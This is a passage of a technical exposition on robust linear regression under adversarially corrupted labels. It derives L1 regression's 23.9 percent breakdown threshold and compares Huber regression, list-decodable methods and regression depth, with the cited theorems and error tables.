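With one feature, least squares takes an average of the slopes $y_i/x_i$ weighted by $x_i^2$, while L1 regression takes a median weighted by $|x_i|$. This median is the slope at which the accumulated weight, in sorted order, reaches half of the total. In the running example, every correct point has a slope of exactly 1, so L1 regression returns 1 as long as the points with false labels have less than half of the total $|x|$. At 5 percent corruption, the outermost points have 14.7 percent of the total, so L1 regression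 makes no error, while the least-squares slope drops to 0.72.

### Deriving the threshold

The argument for many features is almost as short. Suppose there is no dense noise, and let $u = \hat w - w^*$ be the error of the L1 fit. At $w^*$ the correct points have no residual and the false ones have residual $b_i$. The fit minimizes the sum of absolute residuals, so

$$\sum_{\text{correct}} |x_i \cdot u| + \sum_{\text{false}} |b_i - x_i \cdot u| \;\le\; \sum_{\text{false}} |b_i|.$$

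By the triangle inequality, $|b_i - x_i \cdot u|$ is at least $|b_i| - |x_i \cdot u|$. Substituting this makes the sizes of the corruptions cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{\text{correct}} |x_i \cdot u| \;\le\; \sum_{\text{false}} |x_i \cdot u|.$$

An error in direction $v$ is therefore possible only if the points with false labels account for at least half of the total $|x \cdot v|$. The adversary's best choice is to corrupt the $\alpha n$ points with the largest $|x \cdot v|$. If these points account for less than half of the total in every direction, then $u = 0$ and the recovery is exact.

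For standard normal features, $x \cdot v$ is standard normal for every unit vector $v$, so one calculation covers all directions. Let $t$ be the cutoff beyond which a fraction $\alpha$ of the points lie. The average of $|x|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and the part of it from beyond the cutoff is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,e^{-t^2/2}$. The outermost points therefore have the share

$$h(\alpha) = e^{-t^2/2}$$

of the total. This share reaches one half at $t = \sqrt{2\ln 2} \approx 1.177$, and the fraction of points beyond that cutoff is

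$$\alpha_0 = 2\left(1 - \Phi\left(\sqrt{2 \ln 2}\right)\right) \approx 0.239.$$

Karmalkar and Price prove that the threshold holds for finite samples. If $\alpha$ is at least $\epsilon$ below $\alpha_0$, on the order of $p/\epsilon^2$ points are enough, and the probability of failure falls exponentially in $\epsilon^2 n$.

Their proof reaches the exact large-sample threshold because it avoids the union bound over subsets that made the bounds for TORRENT loose. For a fixed direction, the sum over the worst subset is a single random quantity that stays close to its average. The proof therefore needs a union bound only over a grid of directions and, when the coefficients are sparse, over the possible sets of nonzero coefficients.

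### The running example attains the threshold

When the adversary sets the outermost labels to 0 and the true slope is 1, a slope $w$ between 0 and 1 leaves residuals of $(1-w)|x|$ on the correct points and $w|x|$ on the false ones. The sum of absolute residuals is then proportional to

$$(1-w)\,(1 - h(\alpha)) + w\,h(\alpha).$$

This is a straight line in $w$, so its minimum is at one end. As corruption rises past 23.9 percent, the minimum jumps from $w = 1$, where the estimate is exactly right, to $w = 0$, where it is completely wrong.

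A better analysis therefore could not raise the threshold for this method. The same attack works with any number of normally distributed features, and the false labels need not be zeros. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar show in a 2007 paper on privacy that above 23.9 percent, the adversary can almost always make the method return any coefficients it chooses, so the error has no upper limit.

Exhaustive search tolerates almost half of the labels being corrupted because it counts every label equally. L1 regression weights each label by $|x \cdot v|$, so a minority of the labels can have most of the weight.

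### Dense noise

With dense noise, the same steps give one extra term:

$$\sum_{\text{correct}} |x_i \cdot u| - \sum_{\text{false}} |x_i \cdot u| \;\le\; 2\sum_{\text{correct}} |\varepsilon_i|.$$

For normal features in a large sample, the left side is at least $n\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(1 - 2h(\alpha))\,\|u\|_2$. Writing $\overline{|\varepsilon|}$ for the mean absolute noise, we get

$$\|\hat w - w^*\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{1 - 2h(\alpha)}\;\overline{|\varepsilon|} \;\le\; \frac{0.85}{\alpha_0 - \alpha}\;\overline{|\varepsilon|}.$$

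The second form matches Karmalkar and Price's theorem, which bounds the error by an unspecified constant times the mean absolute noise divided by the distance to the threshold.

This argument uses only the total absolute size of the dense noise. The noise need not be random, independent of the features or centered on zero, so the bound holds even if the adversary also chooses this noise.

The bound cannot be improved against such an adversary. In the running example with no false labels, suppose the noise moves the labels of the innermost points, slightly more than 76.1 percent of the total, to 0. Each of these labels moves by at most about 1.18, and the mean absolute noise over all points is 0.40. These points account for more than half of the total $|x|$, so the fitted slope falls from 1 to 0. The error is 2.5 times the mean absolute noise, which matches the formula at $\alpha = 0$.

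The bound therefore doesn't go to zero as $\alpha$ does, unlike the error floor $\sigma\tan(\pi\alpha)$. For normal noise of level $\sigma$, the mean absolute noise is $0.80\sigma$ and the bound becomes $2\sigma/(1 - 2h(\alpha))$, which is $2\sigma$ when no labels are false.

Random noise does far less harm than this. For one normal feature and independent normal noise, we can calculate the largest error an adaptive adversary can cause in a large sample. When the slope is too high by $u$, the correct labels pull it back with average strength $\sqrt{2/\pi}\;u/\sqrt{u^2 + \sigma^2}$ per point. The adversary does best by reversing the pull of the points with the largest $|x|$ among those that pull back. The largest error is the $u$ at which the two effects balance.

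| Corruption index | Share of total $\lvert x\rvert$ on the outermost points | Guarantee for any noise of this size | Largest error with independent normal noise | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.6% | 2.2σ | 0.07σ | 0.03σ |
| 0.05 | 14.7% | 2.8σ | 0.29σ | 0.16σ |
| 0.10 | 25.9% | 4.1σ | 0.59σ | 0.32σ |
| 0.20 | 44.0% | 17σ | 1.85σ | 0.73σ |

With random noise, the error of L1 regression is at most about two and a half times the floor at these corruption levels. For small $\alpha$, the largest error is about $\sigma h(2\alpha)$, which is of order $\sigma\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$. The logarithm appears because the adversary can pick points far from zero, and it disappears in the equal-rate model of Diakonikolas and colleagues.

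The bound also depends on the mean absolute noise, whereas the bounds for TORRENT depend on the root mean square. If one label in 10,000 is off by 1,000 and the rest are exact, the mean absolute noise is 0.1 and the root mean square is 10. A learner can also count the largest noise terms as false labels, as long as the total fraction of false labels stays below the threshold.

L1 regression gains this robustness by giving up some accuracy on clean data. With normal noise and no false labels, it needs about 57 percent more data than least squares for the same accuracy (the exact factor is $\pi/2$). Karmalkar and Price put the figure at 56 percent and note that statisticians have often dismissed the method as inefficient for this reason.

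### Sparse coefficients

If only $k$ of the $p$ true coefficients are nonzero, far fewer data points are enough. Karmalkar and Price minimize the same sum of absolute residuals under the constraint

$$\|w\|_1 = \sum_j |w_j| \le \lambda,$$

where the learner chooses $\lambda$ to be at least $\|w^*\|_1$. The constraint forces the error $u$ to lie mostly on the $k$ coefficients that are truly nonzero, because any weight on the others uses up part of the allowance. The proof then has to control only directions that are close to sparse, and there are far fewer of these to cover.

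The threshold remains 23.9 percent. For a fixed distance to this threshold, the number of data points needed is of order $k\log(p/k)$, the same as without false labels. For $p = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, this expression is about 69, compared with 10,000 for the unconstrained version, although both numbers need multiplying by a constant.

The weak point is the choice of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too small, the constraint excludes the true coefficients, and if it is too large, the error bound gains a term proportional to $(\lambda - \|w^*\|_1)/\sqrt k$. Halving this term takes about four times as many points.

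Earlier methods for sparse coefficients tolerated much less corruption. One approach estimates the coefficients and the corruptions together and penalizes the absolute size of both. Its first version tolerated a fraction of corrupted labels that shrinks as the problem grows. The proof for an improved version allows a constant fraction, which Karmalkar and Price estimate to be below 1 percent. They found no earlier polynomial-time method with a proven tolerance above 1.5 percent for sparse regression with both dense noise and adversarial labels.

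### The same threshold in a privacy problem

Dwork, McSherry and Talwar had found the number 0.239 eleven years earlier, in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* (2007). They studied a curator who holds a database of $p$ secret bits and answers questions about weighted sums of those bits. The curator adds errors to the answers to protect the people in the database. In regression terms, the questions correspond to the features, the secret bits to the true coefficients, and the answers to the labels.

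They prove that an attacker who asks enough random questions can reconstruct nearly the whole database by L1 regression. This works if slightly more than 76.1 percent of the answers are accurate to within a small error, even if the rest are arbitrary. A curator who wants to prevent it must therefore add substantial errors to a large share of the answers. The bound on the attacker's error uses the largest of the small errors, which Karmalkar and Price later replaced with the average.

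The result surprised people who had run simulations. In experiments by Donoho and by Candès and colleagues, L1 regression had succeeded with nearly 30 percent false labels when there were two data points per coefficient, and with 35 percent when there were four. Dwork and colleagues attribute the difference to the experiments' corruptions, which were chosen without regard to the features. The exact limit for noiseless data supports this explanation. When $n = 2p$, no method can guarantee recovery from more than $(n-p)/2$ false labels, or 25 percent, so the experiments at that ratio must have used corruptions milder than the worst case.

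Dwork and colleagues also studied features that are plus or minus 1 with equal probability. The threshold is then lower, though still positive, and they give no value for it. A small calculation shows that it is at most 21.9 percent. Take a direction $v$ that weights six features equally and ignores the rest. The sum of six such features has the following distribution:

| Absolute value of the sum | Fraction of points | Contribution to the average |
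|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/32 | 6/32 |
| 4 | 6/32 | 24/32 |
| 2 | 15/32 | 30/32 |
| 0 | 10/32 | 0 |

The points in the first two rows make up 7/32 of the data and have half of the total weight. An adversary who can change slightly more than 21.9 percent of the labels can therefore make L1 regression get six coefficients wrong by the same amount. With a single plus-or-minus-1 feature, the threshold would be one half, because all points would have the same weight.

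Dwork and colleagues prove that between the lower threshold and 23.9 percent, any large error must be concentrated on a few coefficients. Sums of many plus-or-minus-1 features are close to normal, so errors spread over many coefficients behave as they do with normal features. In the privacy problem, the attacker then gets at most a constant number of bits wrong if the accurate answers contain no error.

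### Smaller powers of the residual

Since the problem is that outlying points have too much weight, one remedy is to reduce the weight further. *Lp regression* minimizes the sum of $|y_i - x_i \cdot w|^r$ for some power $r$ below 1. (The usual name for the power is $p$, which here stands for the number of features.)

The derivation of the threshold still works, because $|a + b|^r \le |a|^r + |b|^r$ for these powers. Recovery is exact if, in every direction $v$, the outermost $\alpha n$ points have less than half of the total $|x \cdot v|^r$. As $r$ goes to zero, $|x \cdot v|^r$ goes to 1 for every point, so each point counts equally and the threshold approaches one half.

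| Power $r$ | Threshold for normal features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.9% |
| 0.5 | 34.1% |
| 0.1 | 46.2% |
| near 0 | near 50% |

Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *The Limits of Error Correction with lp Decoding*, prove that the threshold rises steadily as the power falls and is sharp for every power. But if the positions and signs of the corruptions are fixed in advance, they find that L1 regression tolerates nearly any fraction, while the threshold is two thirds for every power below 1.

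The obstacle is computational, because the sum is no longer convex and has an enormous number of local minima. Every coefficient vector that fits $p$ independent points exactly is a local minimum, since $|z|^r$ rises infinitely steeply from zero and a small move away from the fit adds more to the sum at those $p$ points than it can subtract at the others.

Karmalkar and Price write that the problem seems to be NP-hard in general, and hard even to approximate. A learner can still search for a good local minimum, though the search is not guaranteed to end at the right one. Wang and colleagues cite numerical work in which this approach recovered the coefficients despite more false labels than L1 regression could tolerate.

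### A comparison on one attack

Karmalkar and Price compared L1 regression with TORRENT and with the method of Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, which reduces regression to robust mean estimation. The reduction works because, when the data are clean and the features are uncorrelated and standardized, the average of $x_i y_i$ is close to $w^*$.

The test used 1,000 points with one feature, a true slope of 100 and no dense noise. The adversary set the largest labels to 0, as in the running example, and the share it corrupted ranged from zero to one half. L1 regression and the mean-estimation method stopped recovering the slope at about 23.9 percent corruption. TORRENT failed earlier, at just below 21 percent in a large sample, but this is still well above the 1.5 percent its theorem covers.

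This attack is the worst possible for L1 regression but not for TORRENT, which a stronger attack defeats at 12.3 percent corruption and above. The worst-case gap between the two is therefore larger than the experiment shows. For the mean-estimation method, the experiment shows only that the tolerance is no higher than about 23.9 percent. Karmalkar and Price call the match curious and don't explain it.

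### Can an efficient method reach one half?

In 2018, Karmalkar and Price left open whether any polynomial-time method can tolerate every fraction of false labels below one half. Dwork and colleagues had shown that L1 regression can if the adversary must choose which labels to corrupt without seeing the data. The difficult case is an adversary that sees the data first.

Important progress came from list-decodable learning, where most of the data may be corrupted and the learner returns a short list of candidates. *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, 2019) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for regression in this setting, allowing the corrupted points to have arbitrary features and labels. *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares* (2019) independently reached similar guarantees.

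An adversary can plant exponentially many linear functions that each fit a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the points, so listing them all is impractical. Karmalkar and colleagues instead look for a collection of well-fitted sets that uses all the data points as evenly as possible. The correct points must then appear in the collection, so some of its sets contain many of them. A function that fits many correct points must be close to $w^*$, provided that no direction is nearly perpendicular to a large share of the features. Normally distributed features meet this condition. The algorithm uses the sum-of-squares method to replace the search over subsets with a large convex problem.

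A short list of candidates is enough to find $w^*$ when the correct points are in the majority. The learner keeps a candidate that closely fits a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the labels. At least $(1-2\alpha)n$ of those labels are correct, so the candidate must again be close to $w^*$. *List-Decodable Subspace Recovery* (2020) notes that list decoding in general gives a single answer whenever more than half of the points are correct.

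For whole-point corruption, this settles the question in principle if the correct points are a random sample and the adversary only adds false ones. Under strong contamination, or when the adversary picks which labels to falsify, the remaining correct points are no longer a random sample, so the 2019 theorem does not apply as stated. The property behind it probably still holds, because keeping half of a sample can at most double the share of points that are nearly perpendicular to a given direction. The theorem can therefore probably be extended to both cases, but this would need its own proof.

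None of this yields a usable method, because the running time grows too quickly with $p$. For normal features, the exponent of $p$ is of order $1/\left((1-\alpha)^8\eta^8\right)$, where $\eta$ is the accuracy of the best candidate relative to the largest allowed length of $w^*$. With $\alpha = 0.45$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this expression is about 12 billion. As $\alpha$ approaches one half, the learner also needs a smaller $\eta$ to identify the right candidate.

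Practical methods for false labels have proven tolerances far below one half. *Corruption-tolerant Algorithms for Generalized Linear Models* (2022) proves a tolerance of 0.36 percent against a fully adaptive adversary. In *A Novel Framework for Improving the Breakdown Point of Robust Regression Algorithms*, Fan, Ng and Hu (2023) add a penalty to a thresholding method to keep each new estimate near the previous one. The penalty helps the search escape wrong solutions and provably raises the method's tolerance, but the original method's proven tolerance was only 0.01 percent by Karmalkar and Price's count. Of these methods, L1 regression still has by far the highest proven tolerance among those that are practical with many features.

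Minimizing absolute errors cannot tolerate any false features. In the weighted median, a single point with a large enough $|x|$ has more than half of the total weight and determines the slope by itself. Efficient methods for whole-point corruption exist, but Karmalkar and colleagues note that those before 2019 could handle less than 10 percent. For the simpler task of estimating a mean, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives efficient algorithms that tolerate corruption up to one half for a large class of distributions. Regression has no equally complete result, and in May 2026 Adil and colleagues still described the best efficient trade-off as unknown even for normally distributed features.

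## Bringing the error down to the level the noise allows

The published proofs for TORRENT and L1 regression guarantee only an error of order $\sigma$, even when very few labels are corrupted. For L1 regression this is a weakness of the proof, since the worst-case error with independent normal noise is only $0.07\sigma$ at 1 percent corruption. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, also bound the error of L1 regression only by a multiple of the mean absolute noise. For *Huber regression*, however, they prove a bound whose corruption term shrinks with $\alpha$. Huber regression is a compromise between least squares and L1 regression, and uses a loss function that Peter Huber introduced in 1964.

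### A limit on the pull of each label

Huber's loss squares small residuals and takes the absolute value of large ones. For a cutoff $\gamma$ that the learner chooses,

$$H_\gamma(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le \gamma,\\ \gamma|r| - \tfrac12\gamma^2 & \text{if } |r| > \gamma.\end{cases}$$

The slope of the loss, $\psi(r)$, is the residual clipped to $[-\gamma, \gamma]$. Point $i$ therefore pulls on the coefficients with $\psi(r_i)\,x_i$, so the pull of a false label is at most $\gamma$ times the length of its feature vector.

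At the minimum, the pulls of all the points cancel. Let $u = \hat w - w^*$ be the error. Looking only at the pulls along $u$ and separating correct labels from false ones gives

$$\sum_{\text{correct}} \bigl[\psi(\varepsilon_i) - \psi(\varepsilon_i - x_i\cdot u)\bigr](x_i \cdot u) \;=\; \sum_{\text{all}} \psi(\varepsilon_i)(x_i\cdot u) \;+\; \sum_{\text{false}} \bigl[\psi(r_i) - \psi(\varepsilon_i)\bigr](x_i \cdot u).$$

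The left side is the contribution of the correct labels, which limits the error. A correct label contributes $(x_i\cdot u)^2$ if its residual is below the cutoff at both $w^*$ and $\hat w$. For small $u$ and small $\alpha$, the total is about $\kappa n\|u\|_2^2$, where $\kappa$ is the probability that the noise on a label has magnitude below $\gamma$. With normal noise and $\gamma = \sigma$, $\kappa$ is 0.68.

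The first sum on the right is the effect of ordinary noise. Its terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so it is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{np}\,\|u\|_2$.

The last sum is the adversary's effect. Corrupting a label can at most switch its pull from full strength in one direction to full strength in the other, so each term is at most $2\gamma|x_i\cdot u|$. The sum is largest when the adversary corrupts the points with the largest $|x_i\cdot u|$. These points hold a share $h(\alpha)$ of the total of $|x_i\cdot u|$ over all points, so for normal features the sum is at most about $2\gamma n\sqrt{2/\pi}\,h(\alpha)\|u\|_2$.

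Dividing by $\kappa n\|u\|_2$ gives

$$\|u\|_2 \;\lesssim\; \frac1\kappa\left(\sigma\sqrt{\frac pn} + 2\gamma\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;h(\alpha)\right), \qquad \sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;h(\alpha) \approx \alpha\sqrt{2\log(1/\alpha)}.$$

The argument above holds for small $u$, and convexity extends it to large $u$. If the minimum were far from $w^*$, the pushes would have to match or exceed the resistance at every point between the two, which is impossible because the resistance is stronger at some of those points.

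When $\gamma$ is near $\sigma$, the error is thus of order $\sigma\bigl(\sqrt{p/n} + \alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}\bigr)$. As with L1 regression, the logarithm disappears if the adversary cannot choose points far from zero.

A cutoff that gives more accuracy on clean data gives less resistance to false labels. When the features and noise are normally distributed, we can compute the largest error in a large sample using the same balance of pulls as for L1 regression.

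| Cutoff | Extra data needed on clean data, compared with least squares | Largest error, $\alpha = 0.01$ | Largest error, $\alpha = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (L1 regression) | 57% | 0.07σ | 0.29σ |
| $\sigma$ | 11% | 0.07σ | 0.31σ |
| $1.345\sigma$, a common default | 5% | 0.08σ | 0.34σ |

Huber regression therefore needs much less data than L1 regression and is only slightly less robust. The two have the same breakdown point for normal features, 23.9 percent, because when the estimate is far from the true coefficients, nearly every residual is beyond the cutoff and the Huber loss behaves like the absolute value.

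### A shift for every label

Huber regression has a second form, in which the learner fits a correction $s_i$ to every label along with the coefficients:

$$\min_{w,\,s}\;\; \frac12\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - x_i\cdot w - s_i)^2 + \gamma\sum_{i=1}^n |s_i|.$$

Without the penalty, the shifts would absorb every residual and nothing would determine $w$. With it, a shift pays off only when the residual is large. Fix $w$ and consider one point with residual $r$. If $|r| \le \gamma$, the cheapest shift is zero and the point costs $\frac12r^2$. Otherwise, the cheapest shift reduces the residual to exactly $\gamma$ in absolute value, at a cost of

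$$\tfrac12\gamma^2 + \gamma(|r| - \gamma) = \gamma|r| - \tfrac12\gamma^2.$$

In both cases the loss equals $H_\gamma(r)$, so the two problems have the same solution for $w$. With $\gamma = 1$, for example, a residual of 5 gets a shift of 4 and a loss of 4.5, compared with 12.5 under least squares.

The second form looks like ordinary regression with $n$ extra features, one for each data point. It uses the penalty from the *Lasso*, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. If the true coefficients are sparse and the estimated ones are also penalized, any Lasso program can therefore compute the estimate, as *Out-of-sample error estimate for robust M-estimators with convex penalty* (2020) points out. The points with nonzero shifts are exactly those that the fit treats as outliers. If every nonzero shift had the same penalty, the problem would no longer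 be convex and would become the penalized version of least trimmed squares that Meng and colleagues solve.

The shifts also led to loose error bounds for several years. They are a sparse list of unknowns, so researchers applied standard Lasso results to the coefficients and shifts together. The best bound obtained this way had a corruption term of order $\sigma\sqrt\alpha$, which is $0.1\sigma$ at 1 percent corruption.

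Dalalyan and Thompson (2019), in *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator*, showed that the estimator does better than this bound. The estimated shifts are as inaccurate as the bound suggests, because each large one falls short by $\gamma$, and $\alpha n$ such shortfalls have a root mean square of $\gamma\sqrt\alpha$ over the whole sample. But the shortfalls affect the coefficients only to the extent that they correlate with some combination of the features, $x_i \cdot v$. The sum of products between the shortfalls and $x_i \cdot v$ is at most $\gamma$ times the sum of $|x_i\cdot v|$ over $\alpha n$ points. This is of order $\alpha n\gamma$ up to a logarithm, so the effect on the coefficients is of order $\alpha\gamma$.

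Dalalyan and Thompson call this near-independence of features and shifts *incoherence* and prove it for normal features. It can fail for other features. For example, if each data point had its own feature that was zero for every other data point, no method could distinguish that feature's coefficient from a shift.

### The theorems for adversarial labels

Dalalyan and Thompson's theorem covers normal features, normal noise and coefficients of which only $k$ are nonzero. For uncorrelated features with variance 1, the error is at most a constant times

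$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k\log(p/\delta)}{n}} + \sigma\alpha\log(n/\delta),$$

with probability at least $1 - 4\delta$. The theorem requires $k\log p + \alpha n\log n$ to be at most a small constant times $n$, so the tolerated fraction falls slowly as $n$ grows, like $1/\log n$. The false labels may depend on the features and the noise, because the proof relies on properties that hold for all sets of false labels at once.

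The factor $\log(n/\delta)$ is a product of two square roots, one from the adversary's choice of points and one from the cutoff, which the theorem sets at $\gamma = \sigma\sqrt{8\log(n/\delta)}$ to keep it above the noise on every correct label. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this cutoff is $10.5\sigma$, so a false label can have ten times as much influence on the fit as with $\gamma = \sigma$. In a large sample, the largest error with such a cutoff is about $0.3\sigma$ at 1 percent corruption and $1.7\sigma$ at 5 percent. A learner who wants good accuracy should therefore use a much smaller cutoff. Dalalyan and Thompson describe their constants as too large to be relevant in practice. In their simulation with 1,000 points and 100 features, the error grew linearly with the fraction of false labels up to 25 percent, as the theory predicts.

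Chinot (2019), in *ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems*, removes the logarithm and the assumption of normal noise. For Huber regression without a penalty on the coefficients and with uncorrelated normal features of variance 1, the error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\gamma}{a}\,\max\left(\sqrt{\frac pn},\ \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\ \alpha\right).$$

Here $a$ is a lower bound on the probability that the noise falls in a window slightly narrower than $\pm\gamma$. The noise must be symmetric but can have very heavy tails. Chinot uses $\gamma = 0.83$ and $a = 1/4$ for standard Cauchy noise, which has no mean or variance and would make least squares fail even without an adversary.

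Chinot states the theorem for any number of false labels up to half, but its condition on the noise allows fewer. The window has half-width $\gamma - 18r$, where $r$ is the error bound, so the theorem applies only if $r$ is below $\gamma/18$. Since $r$ is at least $c\gamma\alpha/a$ for some constant $c$, and $a$ is at most 1, $\alpha$ must be below $1/(18c)$.

The adversary in Chinot's theorem is also weaker. It may set the false labels to anything, but the remaining points must be an independent sample from the clean distribution. An adversary that corrupts the outermost points would violate this assumption. Sasai and Fujisawa (2025) make the same distinction in *An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression*. They prove an error bound with a corruption term of order $\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$ when the adversary chooses which labels to corrupt, and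 note that the logarithm disappears when the corrupted labels are at random positions.

An attack on the outermost points produces this logarithm in the error of Huber regression with a fixed cutoff, so a better proof could not remove it.

### Tuning without knowing the noise level or the number of false labels

Huber regression does not use $\alpha$, but it needs a cutoff proportional to the noise level. A cutoff far too large gives corrupted labels too much influence on the fit, and one far too small makes the estimate less efficient.

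With many more points than features, the learner can choose the cutoff using a simple estimate of $\sigma$. It runs L1 regression, which needs no tuning, and divides the median absolute residual by 0.6745. In a large sample, an adversary who controls 5 percent of the labels can move this estimate by less than 20 percent, and the table of cutoffs shows that such a change has little effect.

Sparse coefficients make the problem harder because the penalty on the coefficients must also match the noise level. One solution is to replace the sum of squares in the shift formulation with its square root. If the labels, coefficients and shifts all grow tenfold, every term then grows tenfold, so the same penalty weights work in any units and at any noise level. Without the square root, the squared term would grow a hundredfold and the penalties only tenfold.

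Minsker and colleagues combine this idea with *SLOPE*, a penalty that sorts the coefficients by size and gives the largest ones the largest weights. They apply it to both coefficients and shifts, which removes the need to know how many of either are nonzero. For sub-Gaussian noise, the corruption term is of order $\sigma\alpha\log(1/\alpha)$. If the noise has only $M$ finite moments, the term is $\sigma\alpha^{1-2/M}$, or $\sigma\sqrt\alpha$ when $M = 4$.

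Sasai and Fujisawa improve both terms for the coefficients by alternating between two estimates:

1. Start with a number that is certainly larger than the mean absolute noise.
2. Fit Huber regression with a SLOPE penalty, using a cutoff proportional to the current noise estimate.
3. Divide the points into blocks, average the absolute residuals in each block, and take the median of the averages. Multiply it by 8 to get a new noise estimate that is unlikely to be too small.
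4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

A false label can affect only the average of its own block, so the median of the block averages stays reliable as long as most blocks contain no false labels. After each fit, the coefficient error is a small multiple of the current noise estimate, so the next estimate is smaller, and this continues until the estimate is within a constant factor of the true value. The final corruption term is the mean absolute noise times $\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$, even if the noise has only a finite variance.

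If the model has an intercept, the method first pairs the data points and subtracts one from the other in each pair, which cancels the intercept but can double the fraction of false labels. Knowing the number of false labels helps only with the intercept, where it reduces the term for sub-Gaussian noise from $\alpha\log(1/\alpha)$ to $\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$.

The constants are again far from practical. For normal features, the theorem requires a cutoff of more than 500 times the mean absolute noise. Each block must have more than 36,000 points, and most blocks must contain no false labels, so the proof covers fewer than one false label in 70,000. The intercept theorems allow at most one in 1,000.

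| Method | Corruption term for normal noise | Positions of the false labels | Must the learner know $\sigma$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized Huber regression (Dalalyan and Thompson) | $\sigma\alpha\log n$ | chosen with all the data in view | yes |
| Huber regression (Chinot) | $\sigma\alpha$ | fixed without regard to the data | yes |
| Square-root SLOPE (Minsker and colleagues) | $\sigma\alpha\log(1/\alpha)$ | chosen with all the data in view | no |
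| Alternating Huber regression (Sasai and Fujisawa) | $\sigma\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$ | chosen with all the data in view | no |
| L1 regression (Diakonikolas and colleagues) | $\sigma\alpha$ | by chance, at one rate for all points | no |

Some methods, such as trimming, require $\alpha$. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general method for converting any robust estimator that needs a tight upper bound on $\alpha$ into one that needs no bound and is essentially as accurate.

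Lepski's method is an older technique with the same purpose. The learner runs the estimator for a series of guesses at $\alpha$. Every guess that is large enough gives an answer within a known distance of the truth, so all these answers are close to one another. The learner chooses the smallest guess whose answer is consistent with those for all larger guesses. Computing the known distances requires $\sigma$ or an upper bound on it.

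### Regression depth

With a single normal feature, the median of the ratios $y_i/x_i$ reaches the error floor exactly, because it counts every point once, whatever its $x$. Peter Rousseeuw and Mia Hubert extended this idea to many features in 1999. The *regression depth* of a candidate $w$ is

$$D(w) = \min_{\|v\|_2 = 1}\ \frac1n\,\#\bigl\{i : (x_i\cdot v)(y_i - x_i\cdot w) \ge 0\bigr\}.$$

For a given direction $v$, this counts the points whose residuals would shrink if $w$ moved slightly in that direction. A candidate with low depth is a poor fit because moving it slightly in some direction would shrink nearly all the residuals. With one feature, there are only two directions, and the deepest slope is the median of the label-to-feature ratios.

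A short argument shows why the deepest candidate is accurate. At $w^*$, the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so without false labels the depth is close to one half. The adversary can lower it by at most $\alpha$. The deepest candidate $\hat w = w^* + u$ must therefore have a depth of at least $\frac12 - \alpha$, apart from sampling fluctuations of order $\sqrt{p/n}$. In the direction of $u$, however, only a fraction $\frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan(\|u\|_2/\sigma)$ of the uncorrupted points count toward the depth, and the adversary can add at most $\alpha$ to it. Comparing the two gives

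$$\|u\|_2 \le \sigma\tan(2\pi\alpha) + O\left(\sigma\sqrt{p/n}\right) \quad \text{for small } \alpha.$$

This error is of order $\sigma(\sqrt{p/n} + \alpha)$, with no logarithmic factor, even against an adaptive adversary. *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth* (Gao, 2017) proved that the same rate holds under Huber's contamination model, in which whole data points can be corrupted. No better rate is possible in that model.

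But the computing time grows exponentially with the number of features. The depth of a candidate depends on which points have a positive $x_i \cdot v$, and 10,000 points with 100 features can be divided by sign in about $10^{240}$ ways. The gain over Huber regression is also modest. The bound $\sigma\tan(2\pi\alpha)$ is $0.06\sigma$ at 1 percent corruption and $0.32\sigma$ at 5 percent, close to the largest errors of Huber regression with $\gamma = \sigma$. The true worst case for depth may be lower, but no method can go below the floor, which is a little less than half of Huber regression's largest error at 1 percent and about half at 5 percent.

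*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2023) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm with an error of order $\alpha$, without the extra logarithm, when the corrupted data points are chosen at random. It runs in almost linear time and needs $p/\alpha^2$ points, up to logarithmic factors.

The consistent estimator for the equal-rate model is a variant of depth that counts only points with $|x_i\cdot v|$ above a threshold. With one feature, this amounts to L1 regression on the outer points alone. The same amount of corruption does less harm there, because a given error in the label corresponds to a smaller error in the slope. This method would fail badly against an adaptive adversary. Of 10,000 points with a standard normal feature, about 455 lie beyond $|x| = 2$, and an adversary with a 5 percent budget could corrupt all of their labels.

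### When more data stops helping

Suppose we have 10,000 data points with 100 uncorrelated normal features, and the noise has $\sigma = 1$. Least squares on clean data would give an error of about $\sqrt{100/10{,}000} = 0.1$. Huber regression with $\gamma = 1$ has a sampling error of 0.105, because it is slightly less efficient on clean data.

The adversary controls 100 labels at $\alpha = 0.01$ and 500 at $\alpha = 0.05$. In a large sample, it can cause errors of 0.073 and 0.31, respectively. Since it sees the noise, it can push the estimate in the direction of the existing sampling error, so the error it causes roughly adds to the sampling error.

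| Data points | Sampling error | Total error, $\alpha = 0.01$ | Total error, $\alpha = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.105 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 0.033 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| No limit, best possible method | 0 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

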